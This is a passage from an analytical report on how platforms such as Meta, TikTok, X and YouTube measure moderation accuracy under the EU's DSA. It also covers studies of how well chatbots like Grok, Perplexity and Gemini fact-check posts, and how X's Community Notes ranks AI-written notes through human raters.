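It also fits "false" labels badly. The rows for precision and recall cover "automatically removed content", but a labelled post usually stays up. For labels and warnings, the instructions require an outline of the platform's policies. On a literal reading, a platform could comply in full without publishing an error rate for its labels.

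### What the platforms reported

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the overall figures from the first reports on the new template. The table below shows the figures for Meta's two platforms, TikTok, X and YouTube in the second half of 2025. They are totals for all automated moderation, including matters such as nudity and fraud, and none is specific to misinformation. Platforms have since published another round of reports, which the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* lists under August 2026.

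The last column is not in the reports. Every error is either a missed violation or a wrong removal, so if a platform's three figures come from a single sample, they determine what share of that sample broke the rules:

share = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
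| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | about 1% or less |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | 75% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1% |

The implied shares are rough. Facebook and Instagram seem to have rounded to the nearest whole per cent, and a platform may have averaged several systems or countries. Snapchat must have done something similar, because its reported 84 per cent accuracy, 94 per cent precision and 95 per cent recall cannot all come from a single sample. Precision and recall that high would require accuracy of at least about 90 per cent. Even so, implied shares ranging from 1 to 96 per cent strongly suggest that the platforms did not measure the same thing. YouTube's figures are consistent with a sample of ordinary uploads, and TikTok's with a sample of videos that someone already had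 reason to suspect.

YouTube's figures resemble those of a program that labels nothing. Its system caught 15 of every 10,000 violating items, a recall of 0.15 per cent, but was 98.9 per cent accurate because about 99 per cent of the content was acceptable. Perhaps YouTube lets software act alone only in rare cases and counts each item removed by a person as a miss. For advertisements, which YouTube reported separately, recall was 99.96 per cent.

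TikTok's precision of 97.6 per cent and recall of 93.8 per cent look like the most impressive combination after X's. Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, comes closest to defining the precision figure, reporting that later checks confirmed 97.6 per cent of automated decisions as correct. The same passage states that TikTok's systems acted on 93.8 per cent of violating content without human review, which exactly matches the recall figure.

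It seems likely, then, that TikTok reported as "recall" the share of its enforcement that machines carried out on their own, which, unlike true recall, ignores violations that nobody found. If there were 10,000 violating videos and TikTok found 1,000 of them, 938 by software and 62 by staff, the software's share of the finds would be 93.8 per cent, but its recall would be 9.4 per cent. This reading would also explain why the implied sample consists almost entirely of violations.

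The precision figure may still be sound if TikTok drew its checks at random from all automated removals. But even a low error rate produces many mistakes when a platform removes this much content. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them automatically, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). If 2.4 per cent of those automated removals were wrong, as in late 2025, TikTok made about 2.3 million mistakes in six months.

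X's precision of 99.8 per cent would mean two wrong removals in a thousand. According to an earlier edition of X's *DSA Transparency Report*, reviewers confirm that a detection method is accurate enough before X launches it, and X monitors it afterwards. A test before launch can't show how accurate the method will be on later news. X usually responds to a false post with a Community Note, which doesn't remove the post, so high precision in removals is little evidence that X's corrections are true.

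Meta also publishes worldwide precision figures outside its DSA reports. Meta says precision averaged about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram at the end of June 2026. In the third quarter of 2025, it was above 90 per cent on Facebook and above 87 per cent on Instagram. The 2025 figure means that up to 13 per cent of Instagram's removals worldwide could have been mistakes, while Instagram reported a 3 per cent error rate for automated moderation in the EU. These figures don't contradict each other, because the worldwide one covers all removals, but "Instagram's precision" could refer to either measure.

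### What a high precision leaves out

Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube all have a number in the recall row, but true recall takes a lot of work to measure because the tester has to look for false posts among those that the system left unlabelled. In the worked example, the loose classifier leaves 971,200 posts unlabelled, and 1,000 of them are false. A random sample of 10,000 unlabelled posts would contain about ten false ones. Checking the sample could take 5,000 hours at half an hour per post, the most that the fact-checkers in Allen and colleagues' study spent on an article. With only ten false posts found, the estimate of recall could vary by chance between about 83 and 95 per cent. Testers can reduce the work by sampling more heavily among posts that the classifier nearly labelled, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling in the calculation and still check some posts that it rated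 unlikely to be false.

Platforms have sometimes used appeals as an easier source of evidence about errors. TikTok's *DSA Transparency Report September 2023* (2023) treats the outcomes of users' appeals as the relevant measure of its automation, but appeals can reveal only the mistakes that somebody contests. In 2019, experts commissioned by Facebook warned against relying on reversal rates alone and asked for precision and recall, according to DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*.

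Reviewers can also distort the results of a sample check. A reviewer who sees that a post has been labelled false may accept the label when unsure. Suppose reviewers of the loose classifier's 28,800 labels recognise every correct label but also accept half of the wrong ones. They will confirm 18,900 labels, and measured precision will be 66 per cent instead of 31. Hiding the labels and mixing labelled posts with unlabelled ones avoids this, because reviewers can't guess which posts were labelled. The account of TikTok's checks uses the phrase "confirmed correct", which doesn't make clear whether the checkers already knew how the system had classified each post.

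Platforms may have hardly anyone to check accuracy in some languages. Of the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied, only Facebook and Instagram gave accuracy figures for all 24 official EU languages. In *Et glansbillede af gennemsigtighed* (2026), the Danish government's Center for sociale medier, tech og demokrati counted the moderators that the two platforms share. It found 2,961 who spoke Spanish, three who spoke Estonian, two who spoke Latvian and one who spoke Maltese. Unless Meta uses other people for its accuracy checks, it measures accuracy in Maltese against one person's judgement.

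Reported rates can also change because reviewers work differently. Meta's published prevalence of nudity on Instagram rose in late 2025 from 0.06–0.07 per cent to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the apparent increase to new reviewer training and procedures, which changed how reviewers classified the samples. If such changes can raise the measured rate by roughly half for nudity, a relatively clear category, they could presumably affect the rate for misleading claims at least as much.

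"Correct" in these reports means correct under the platform's rules. Meta leaves most misinformation up, so a moderator's decision to leave a false post alone usually counts as correct. Similarly, an audit of the matching between fact-checks and posts would probably count the label on the Kyiv Independent's Lavra post as a success, even though the fire was real. To find out whether labels mislead people, an auditor would have to check the claim that readers take from the post.

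The reports make it hard even to count decisions about misinformation. Meta placed 70 per cent of Facebook's moderation decisions and 49 per cent of Instagram's in an unclear "other" category, according to the Danish centre. Meta also files separate reports under the EU's code on disinformation. One on disinfocode.eu describes how fact-checkers' ratings apply to advertisements and gives the number of ads Meta removed, but that number doesn't show how many were removed correctly.

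A six-month average can also hide a bad week. Meta says its error rate was steady in the last quarter of 2025, except that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period". It does not say how long that period was or what the bug affected. The Lavra labels might likewise barely change an average, but that average would not reflect what people posting about the attack experienced that week.

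### Two records of the same decisions

Outsiders can't repeat a platform's accuracy test, so Trujillo and colleagues made a more modest check of whether the platforms' two official accounts of their moderation agree. A platform must send a short record, called a statement of reasons, to a public EU database for each restriction it imposes. It also totals its decisions in the half-yearly report. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents the matching categories in the new template as a way to compare the two at scale.

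The researchers collected all 630 million statements that eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 and checked them against the platforms' reports. They compared user numbers, delays, automation, and the actions platforms took on their own initiative or after users' notices. They also scored the quality of each platform's reporting from 1 to 5. The table shows how many actions platforms took on their own initiative under their terms and conditions, a number that should be the same in the statements and the reports.

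| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |

Meta's report and the database list roughly the same number of actions. TikTok's report lists about 90 million more actions than the database does, and YouTube's lists around 176 times as many. X sends the database only decisions about illegal content, so nearly 21 million of its actions have no public record.

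The records are also inconsistent about how much of the work is automated, which makes it harder to tell what an accuracy figure covers. Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automation in their reports, yet they marked none of their statements in the database as fully automated. X marked nearly all of its statements as involving no automation, although it usually acted the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues consider this combination implausible.

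The template also did not produce the breakdown by language that the law requires. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave accuracy figures by country, but a figure for Belgium doesn't show whether a system works worse in Dutch than in French. Pinterest gave no breakdown by country or language, and X covered seven languages. Some of the statements were also late, with a median delay of 17.6 days for TikTok and 30.9 days for X.

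These mismatches could arise without anyone falsifying data. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams within a company fill in the two records and interpret the same terms differently. The mismatch is clearest at X, whose statements in the database scored 1 out of 5, the lowest possible, while its report scored 4.67, the same as Meta's. The report's score is based on whether the file is complete, consistent and well formatted, and does not depend on whether X's 99.8 per cent precision figure is right.

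The study can test only the platforms' records, because the database doesn't contain the posts. A researcher can learn when a platform restricted a video and on what grounds, but can't find the video and judge the decision. So the inconsistencies are a good reason to distrust comparisons between platforms, but they don't show that the accuracy figures are too high. Checking those figures would require access to the posts, which the DSA's independent auditors and approved researchers might obtain.

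### Meta's language models and the 13 per cent

Meta announced in March 2026 that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) summarises Financial Times reporting on the change. By June, language models were deciding roughly half of the review requests that would once have gone to people. Meta aims to automate at least 90 per cent of reviews for some kinds of violation by the end of the year. The company told the newspaper that its models make 13 per cent fewer errors than human reviewers and catch 10 per cent more violations. Some employees have warned that the change is happening too fast and with too little oversight.

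The models may well be better. Human reviewers work quickly and get tired, and Meta said in December 2025, without giving numbers, that language models had beaten both its reviewers and its older software in a test on accounts that impersonate celebrities. But spotting an impersonator is a narrow task with a fairly clear answer, and success at it doesn't show that a model can tell whether a claim about a war or a vaccine is misleading.

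The 13 per cent reduction is hard to interpret without the original error rate. If reviewers get 10 decisions in 100 wrong, a 13 per cent reduction leaves 8.7 wrong, and if they get 30 wrong, it leaves about 26. The announcement could be the same in either case, but few people would want to give half of all reviews to a system that is wrong about a quarter of the time.

A total that combines missed violations and wrong removals can hide a rise in wrong removals. Suppose reviewers face 1,000 violations, catch 800, miss 200 and also wrongly remove 200 acceptable posts, for 400 errors in all. A model that catches 10 per cent more violations catches 880 and misses 120. If it makes 13 per cent fewer errors overall, it makes 348, so 228 of them must be wrong removals. Both of Meta's claims would then be true even though wrong removals had risen by 14 per cent. These numbers are invented, and the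 real ones may be much more favourable to the models, but Meta's two percentages aren't enough to tell.

Wallace's account of the claim also omits how the model and the reviewers were compared. The model may have judged the same posts as the reviewers or easier ones, and the reviewers may have been generalists working at normal speed or specialists with time to think. People or another model must have decided which answers were right. A human panel's mistakes may have counted against the model, as happened to the AI judge in *NewsBench*, or a similar model may have shared mistakes with the one being tested, which the test could not detect. The 13 per cent figure is not broken down by type of violation, so it may not cover misinformation at all, especially since outside fact-checkers, not Meta's reviewers, rate posts as false.

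Meta's own figures provide some indirect evidence. Precision on Instagram rose from above 87 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to around 92 per cent by the middle of 2026, as the models were coming into use. But a platform can also raise precision by removing only the obvious cases, as with the strict threshold in the worked example. The Danish centre cites research by Digitalt Ansvar, a Danish organisation, which found that Meta cut moderation on Instagram in the EU by 74 per cent during 2025. It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from better judgement and how much from removing less content.

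In March 2026, Meta announced that it was also beginning to use AI to measure how much violating content remains on its platforms, and that its next reports would reflect the change. The next enforcement report shows nudity on Facebook falling from 0.10–0.11 per cent to 0.07–0.08 per cent, which Meta attributes to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. That may well be right, but the figure would also fall if the AI that measures the problem missed the same pictures as the AI that removes them, because those pictures would stay on the site uncounted. Having people classify a sample without seeing either system's answer would distinguish between the two explanations.

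A lower error rate may still come with worse individual failures. Human reviewers make different mistakes, so two copies of a post may get different decisions, and a single misjudgement affects few copies. One model applied to every copy is likely to repeat its mistake on all of them, as the matching software did with the Lavra photographs. Error rates also give every mistake the same weight. On 17 October 2026 Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta blamed its automated systems, though not the language models that review posts. That suspension would count at most once in an error rate, the same as a wrongly deleted holiday photo.

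## How accurate chatbots are as fact-checkers

Outsiders can't repeat Meta's or TikTok's accuracy tests, but anyone can ask a chatbot whether a post is true and then check the answer. On X, the questions and answers are public. For *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) collected the English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. The total has changed as the researchers revised the paper. Indicator reported almost 1.4 million requests, the February 2026 abstract gives 1,671,841, and the total in a September 2026 version was 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren.

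### Grok and Perplexity against human fact-checkers

Renault and colleagues compared Grok's and Perplexity's ratings of 100 posts with those of human fact-checkers. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 per cent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 per cent. The fact-checkers agreed with one another 64.0 per cent of the time, so a very good human would score roughly that on this test. Grok scored 9.5 points lower and Perplexity 6.3. Both gaps are statistically significant, but 100 posts are too few to measure their size precisely.

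In the September version, which uses 188 posts, Wack and Warren put Grok-3's agreement at 57.9 per cent, against 59.3 per cent among the fact-checkers. The gap has narrowed to 1.4 percentage points, but more than half of the change comes from the fact-checkers agreeing less on the larger sample. Wack and Warren don't say whether Grok-3 was answering on X or through its application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send questions to the model. This matters because the February abstract reports that Grok did better through the API than on X, with no significant difference between the API answers and the fact-checkers.

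These agreement rates don't distinguish slight disagreements from opposite ratings, but the comparison between the two bots does. Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 per cent of the posts both rated. On 13.6 per cent, one rated the claim true and the other false, and on the remaining third they differed less sharply.

Wack and Warren ran a similar check on Grok's replies from January and February 2026. They gave a sample of the posts to Perplexity's search-based model, which agreed with 84.2 per cent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 per cent of its "false" ones, excluding claims it could not resolve. This agreement is only limited evidence of accuracy, because two systems that search the same web can easily make the same mistake.

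Users can't easily check the replies either. Only 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers in that study named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent referred to unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute teaches people to leave a doubtful post and look for reliable sources elsewhere. In Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds*, he complains that X users are asking Grok instead.

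In a survey experiment by Renault and colleagues with 1,592 Americans, reading a chatbot's fact-check made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. When people knew which bot had written the answer, their reactions to Grok depended on their party. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, studied 169,137 exchanges with the bot from the spring of 2025 and found that 76.8 per cent of users used Grok only once. Replies typically had small audiences, but a mistake matters more when hundreds of people ask about the same viral post.

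### An exam with the answers on the web

In the largest of these tests, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that the fact-checker PolitiFact had rated between 2007 and October 2024 (*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, 2025). The models came from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-R1. Each had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from True to Pants on Fire, or reply that it had too little information.

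The researchers scored the answers with a measure called macro F1. For each rating, F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An F1 score is high only when precision and recall are both high. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings, so a model can't score well by getting only the most common rating right. Guessing at random would give about 0.17 at best, and a perfect score is 1.

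Standard models working from memory scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models built to reason at length before answering did not consistently do better. Where their scores rose, the average gain was 0.06, and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored 0.03 lower than the standard version. The scores were low partly because the test was very hard. A model that answered False when PolitiFact had chosen Mostly False got no credit, and the Washington Post's fact-checkers often differ from PolitiFact by that much. DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which GPT-3, a much older model, got nearly 70 per cent right when it only had to separate true from false.

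Web search helped some models a great deal, raising GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and that of the smaller GPT-4o mini by 0.35. Google's models did slightly worse with search than without it, probably because they hardly used it. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave a web address in only 14 of its roughly 6,000 answers. GPT-4o's answers linked 46 per cent of the time to PolitiFact's own article on the claim, which contained the verdict the model was being tested on.

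The researchers then built a database of summaries of PolitiFact's articles and gave each model the three, six or nine summaries closest to the claim. Scores rose by 233 per cent on average, and GPT-4o reached 0.90. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that these models are held back mainly by a lack of access to the right information, and less by their reasoning.

Every summary in the experiment ended with PolitiFact's verdict, and the right summary was among the top three 96 per cent of the time. A model could therefore score well by recognising the claim and copying the rating, much as Meta's software copies a rating to matching posts. This is useful, because old falsehoods circulate for years and a chatbot can recognise one in new wording. But the experiment doesn't show whether the models could judge evidence. Testing that would require removing the verdicts from the summaries and leaving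 the evidence in.

Even tests without an answer key can overstate a model's accuracy by giving it evidence published after the claim was made. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, worked out the publication dates of the evidence pages in AVeriTeC, a public collection of fact-checked claims. The model's accuracy was 78.2 per cent when it was given only pages that demonstrably existed at the time of the claim, and 84.4 per cent when it was given all the pages. About half of the gap came from hindsight, and the other half arose because many old pages have no usable date and were excluded, which left the model with less evidence.

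A model may also judge a claim correctly because the answer was in its training data. Lu and Setiawan asked Qwen3-14B, a fairly small Chinese model, to judge claims without any evidence. It recognised 42 per cent of the true claims, but only 13 per cent after software hid the names of people, places and organisations. Errors in hiding the names probably caused some of that drop. In a claim about a Russian vaccine, for example, the software labelled COVID-19 as a person, so the model had to judge whether an unnamed country had developed a vaccine against an unnamed person.

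### The airport video

Users often ask about a post before anyone has published a fact-check of it. In Wack and Warren's data, Grok replied after a median of 59 seconds. Few of the posts displayed a Community Note, and when one appeared, it typically came 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok. During those hours, the bot has to rely on whatever news reports and posts it can find.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025, the first days of the conflict. The lab, which investigates disinformation, used GPT-4.1 to pick out nearly 130,000 posts about the war, almost half of which concerned misinformation and verification. These posts show how people used Grok, but the evidence on accuracy comes from a handful of cases that researchers read closely, so the lab can't estimate an error rate for the whole set.

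An uploader presented an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport as real footage of Ben Gurion Airport in Tel Aviv, and it drew over 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under the video 353 times and got 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared, 31 per cent of the replies said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport, and a further 3 per cent said the damage was real but at another airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute.

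Such contradictions are possible because a language model usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates. The wording of the question and the search results also vary from one request to the next. An evaluator who asked Grok about the airport video once would have had about a 69 per cent chance of getting a reply that didn't place the damage in Tel Aviv, and might have concluded that Grok could handle the video. With five independent attempts, the chance of getting at least one reply that wrongly names Tel Aviv rises to 84 per cent.

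Some of the wrong replies were based on true information. Grok cited a Houthi missile attack on Ben Gurion Airport the previous month as the cause of the damage shown in one fake video. Asked about another, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it relied on reports about the fighting from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. The reports were accurate, but they could not show where the video came from. Human fact-checkers can make this mistake too, and they usually guard against it by tracing the footage to its first appearance.

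Grok also seems to have misread the airport video. It told some users that the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", when the only text in it was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic. It handled a rumour without pictures well. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said it could not verify a claim that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel.

Grok's answers about the airport footage improved once it could cite a Community Note written by people. The note was visible by 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it a minute later. It cited the note 67 times, although some replies still called the footage real. Relying on notes would be risky if a bot also used ones that raters had not approved. Of the 4,565 posts in Wack and Warren's sample that had attracted at least one note, only 968 displayed one, so most of the notes a bot could copy would have lacked the raters'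 approval.

### The National Guard photographs

On 9 June 2025, the San Francisco Chronicle published two photographs of National Guard troops asleep on floors in Los Angeles, where President Trump had sent them in response to protests. Governor Gavin Newsom posted the pictures on X the same day. One of the first replies asked why they were so grainy and included a screenshot of an answer from ChatGPT, which wrongly identified the troops as soldiers and Marines at Kabul airport during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in 2021.

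According to *How AI chatbots falsely described photos Gavin Newsom shared of sleeping troops* (Tuquero, 2025), the answer gave a title for the set of photographs, a date taken (19 August 2021), a date posted (22 August) and a source, the US military's public image library. It cited the picture's metadata, the information a camera stores in an image file, for the date taken. Other users then accused Newsom of passing off a scene from Joe Biden's presidency as Trump's doing, and Grok gave the same wrong location under posts that shared the pictures.

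Tuquero, a reporter at PolitiFact, searched the military library for those dates, using words such as "Kabul" and "rest", and found neither photograph. Reverse image searches, which look for earlier copies of a picture, found none from before 9 June. The Chronicle had credited a source directly involved in the deployment. PolitiFact rated the accusation against Newsom Pants on Fire, and the woman who had posted the screenshot withdrew her claim after running her own image search.

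ChatGPT had most likely produced the kind of caption that usually accompanies such a picture, including dates. People reasonably take precise details as a sign that someone has looked them up, so invented ones do a lot of damage. Grok may have made the same mistake independently, since the Kabul evacuation produced many similar photographs. It may also have picked up the error from X, because it draws on current posts there and users were already repeating ChatGPT's answer. In that case, anyone who consulted both bots would have mistaken a repeated error for independent confirmation.

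This false positive was unusual because thousands of people concluded that a true report was false without anyone having to label Newsom's post.

### Tests of newer models

Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, so these failures may not persist. Full Fact, the British fact-checking charity, began a trial in February 2026. Just before publishing an article, its reporters used APIs to ask Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and Grok 4 a neutral question about the claim. They asked again after publication.

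Full Fact recorded 39 major chatbot errors in five months, 33 of them before its own articles appeared. By a count of its published list, 27 of those 33 concerned a picture or video. Grok was involved in 23 of the 33, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest Gemini model, in seven. Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Pro all accepted as real a fake photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair plane. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly called real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated.

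Publishing a fact-check often fixed the error. All the models that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer afterwards. But Gemini 3.1 Pro kept calling the market fire AI-generated, and Grok corrected an error about New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but added that he was not the mayor. Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated from the 39 errors. They do show that problems with images weren't limited to the 2025 models.

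Grok's performance on X during the 2026 war with Iran suggests the same. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* covers its errors in March. *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, by the Persian-language fact-checking organisation Factnameh, describes how Grok identified footage of an Israeli strike on Gaza as recent footage from Tehran. Yet ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that Grok was sometimes right about the war, citing Factnameh and other fact-checkers as its evidence.

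Text-based tests of newer models also find many errors. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2, on ten false claims in January and found that they repeated the falsehoods more than 28 per cent of the time. Lenz tested models including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro on 1,000 claims. The models' ratings differed by two or more steps on a four-step scale for about 343 of the claims, according to Particle News.

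| Test | Systems | Material | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renault and colleagues | Grok and Perplexity bots on X, 2025 | 100 posts | Human fact-checkers | 54.5% and 57.7% agreement |
| DeVerna and colleagues | 15 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 | More than 6,000 claims | PolitiFact's six ratings | F1 of 0.1–0.3 from memory, up to 0.90 with summaries |
| DFRLab | Grok on X, June 2025 | One fake video, 312 replies | Video known to be fake | 31% placed the damage in Tel Aviv before the note |
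| NewsGuard | 11 chatbots, January 2026 | 10 false claims | NewsGuard's verdicts | More than 28% repeated |
| Full Fact | Gemini 2.5 and 3.1, ChatGPT 5, Grok 4, 2026 | Claims it was about to check | Its own articles | 39 major errors |

The low scores in DeVerna and colleagues' study came from models from 2024 and early 2025 when they answered from memory, without search, so they no longer describe today's chatbots. The newer tests use different tasks and don't provide a replacement score on PolitiFact's scale. The finding that a published fact-check greatly helps a chatbot has held up well, since Full Fact saw the same effect with newer models. For breaking news and pictures, Full Fact's trial is now better evidence than DFRLab's of what models can do, but DFRLab tested the bot that people on X were using.

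### The same model on X and through an API

OpenAI and Google both objected to Full Fact's method. OpenAI pointed out that the API is not the ChatGPT that consumers use, and that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. A model that can't open a link may have to guess what the image or video shows from the surrounding text. Google said that the models were out of date and that the way Full Fact accessed them was unrepresentative. It added that the Gemini website "consistently debunked" the same claims in its own retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when fact-checks of the claims were probably already online, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have responded before they appeared.

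The companies' general point is sound, and Renault and colleagues' results for Grok support it. A model's name identifies only part of the system that answers a question. The operator writes standing instructions for the model, chooses its search tools and decides how long it may work on an answer. On X, Grok has a humorous persona and replies in public, usually within about a minute. A developer using the API can omit the persona, attach the original image and allow more time. A developer can also often request a particular version of the model, whereas the operator of a public bot can replace the model without telling anyone.

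The surrounding conversation also differs. The thread under Newsom's post contained ChatGPT's false caption and people repeating it, which may have misled Grok. A researcher who sent the same two photographs through an API would have left that thread out.

Information about the poster can also affect a verdict. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) sent 800 PolitiFact claims to seven commercial models in October, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and varied the profile of the supposed poster. All seven were more suspicious of a poster with two earlier posts rated false, but none was more suspicious of people in lower-status jobs. The false posts raised the rating by 1.3 to 7 points in the six models that used a scale from 0 to 100 for how likely the claim was to be false. A poster's record is reasonable evidence, but a test that sends only the claim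 can't detect its effect.

To find out what X's users are told, an evaluator must ask the public bot under real posts while the news is still breaking. The evaluator should ask several times and record when each note or fact-check appears. The sample must include true posts, because a bot that called everything false would score perfectly on NewsGuard's ten claims, which were all false. Human fact-checkers should then rate the posts without seeing the bot's replies.

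Sending the same posts through the API as well, with the original images attached, would help show why the bot gets them wrong. If the model gets them right through the API but wrong on X, the likely causes are the instructions, the search tools or the thread, and X could fix those without waiting for a better model. If it also fails through the API, as Grok 4 did with the Ryanair window, changing the bot's settings on X is less likely to help.

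## AI-written notes approved by human raters

X shows an AI-written Community Note to the public only if volunteer raters who usually disagree find it helpful. By contrast, nobody checks Grok's replies to questions on X before they appear. X admitted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Li, De and colleagues (2025), three of whom work on Community Notes at X, had proposed the arrangement a few months earlier in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*. They wanted AI to write notes alongside people, who would remain the "ultimate evaluator and arbiter of what is helpful".

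How well this protects readers from false corrections depends on what the raters notice and on how X turns their ratings into a decision.

### The bridging formula

Raters mark a note helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, which X's software records as 1, 0.5 or 0. The software then searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings in the system. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the current formula, which in simpler letters is:

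predicted rating = *m* + *g* + *h* + *pq*

Here *m* is the general average, *g* is how generous this rater tends to be, and *h* is the note's own term, which serves as its helpfulness score. *p* and *q* are the positions of the rater and the note on an axis of disagreement. The software isn't given a meaning for this axis and works out the positions from who has agreed with whom in the past. The positions closely track political ideology, with left-leaning raters below zero and right-leaning raters above.

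If a rater and a note are on the same side, *pq* is positive, and the formula attributes some of the rater's approval to their shared outlook. Only the remaining approval can raise *h*. X shows the note if *h* is at least 0.40, *q* is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some smaller checks. A note's status can change until the note is two weeks old, and then it locks.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes as either helpful or not helpful. Eighty of them are at −1 on the axis and 20 are at +1. All are equally generous (*g* = 0), and *m* is 0.3.

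| | Helpful votes at −1 | Helpful votes at +1 | Overall approval | *q* | *h* | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | −0.5 | 0.2 | No |
| Note B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 | Yes |

For note A, the average rating is 1 on the left and 0 on the right, so 0.3 + *h* − *q* = 1 and 0.3 + *h* + *q* = 0, which gives *h* = 0.2 and *q* = −0.5. For note B, both averages are 0.8, so *h* = 0.5 and *q* = 0. The two notes would tie in a simple vote.

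The real calculation also pulls *h* towards zero when a note has few ratings. Laprevotte works out that this is like adding about nine ratings of zero helpfulness. With 100 ratings, note B's score drops from 0.5 to 0.46 and it still passes. With 20 ratings in the same proportions, it would score 0.35 and fail, and it would need 36 to pass. This stops a handful of friends from getting a note shown on a post, but it also leaves many good notes unresolved. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unresolved notes that had cleared the other main checks. About a third of them, 178,783, would have passed with more ratings of the same kind. But 68.8 per cent of the older notes in that group got no ratings from established raters after the first three days.

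Under this formula, marking a note helpful can also lower its score. If an unusually generous rater with *g* = 0.4 marks note B helpful, subtracting *m* and *g* leaves only 0.3 of that approval. That is less than note B's current score, so the vote lowers it.

### How X admits and rations AI writers

Anyone who accepts X's developer terms can try to run an AI note writer. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the admission test, which covers a writer's latest 50 trial notes. At least 95 per cent must have working links, and a classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98 per cent. Another model scores whether the notes address the post's claims without adding opinion. The test doesn't check whether the notes are true.

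After admission, an AI writer's daily quota depends on its hit rate, which is the number of its notes that raters approved minus the number they rejected, divided by the total number it wrote. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows 500. Human writers have no such quota. Raters approve 10.4 per cent of human notes that have attracted enough attention and reject 9.0 per cent, for a hit rate of about 1.4 per cent.

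X runs the largest AI writer itself. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, the company behind X, call it the Community Writer. In June 2026 it wrote 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of the notes shown to the public. It uses Grok 4.20 and a version of Grok trained on what people had previously found helpful.

Most of the Community Writer's decisions never reach a human rater. During four weeks in June, the broadest of X's feeds for AI writers contained 682,889 posts that at least one user had questioned in some way, for instance by asking Grok whether they were true. A model discarded 83 per cent of them after predicting which would get an approved note. The writers drafted notes on 76,787 of the rest, and other models rejected most of the drafts. The Community Writer submitted notes on 8,981 posts, and raters approved notes on 946. Raters therefore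 judged its notes on about 1.3 per cent of the posts in that feed.

Raters can stop a bad note but can't approve one that the software discarded. They can write their own notes, though, and on 30 per cent of the posts with a published note in June, all the proposed notes came from humans.

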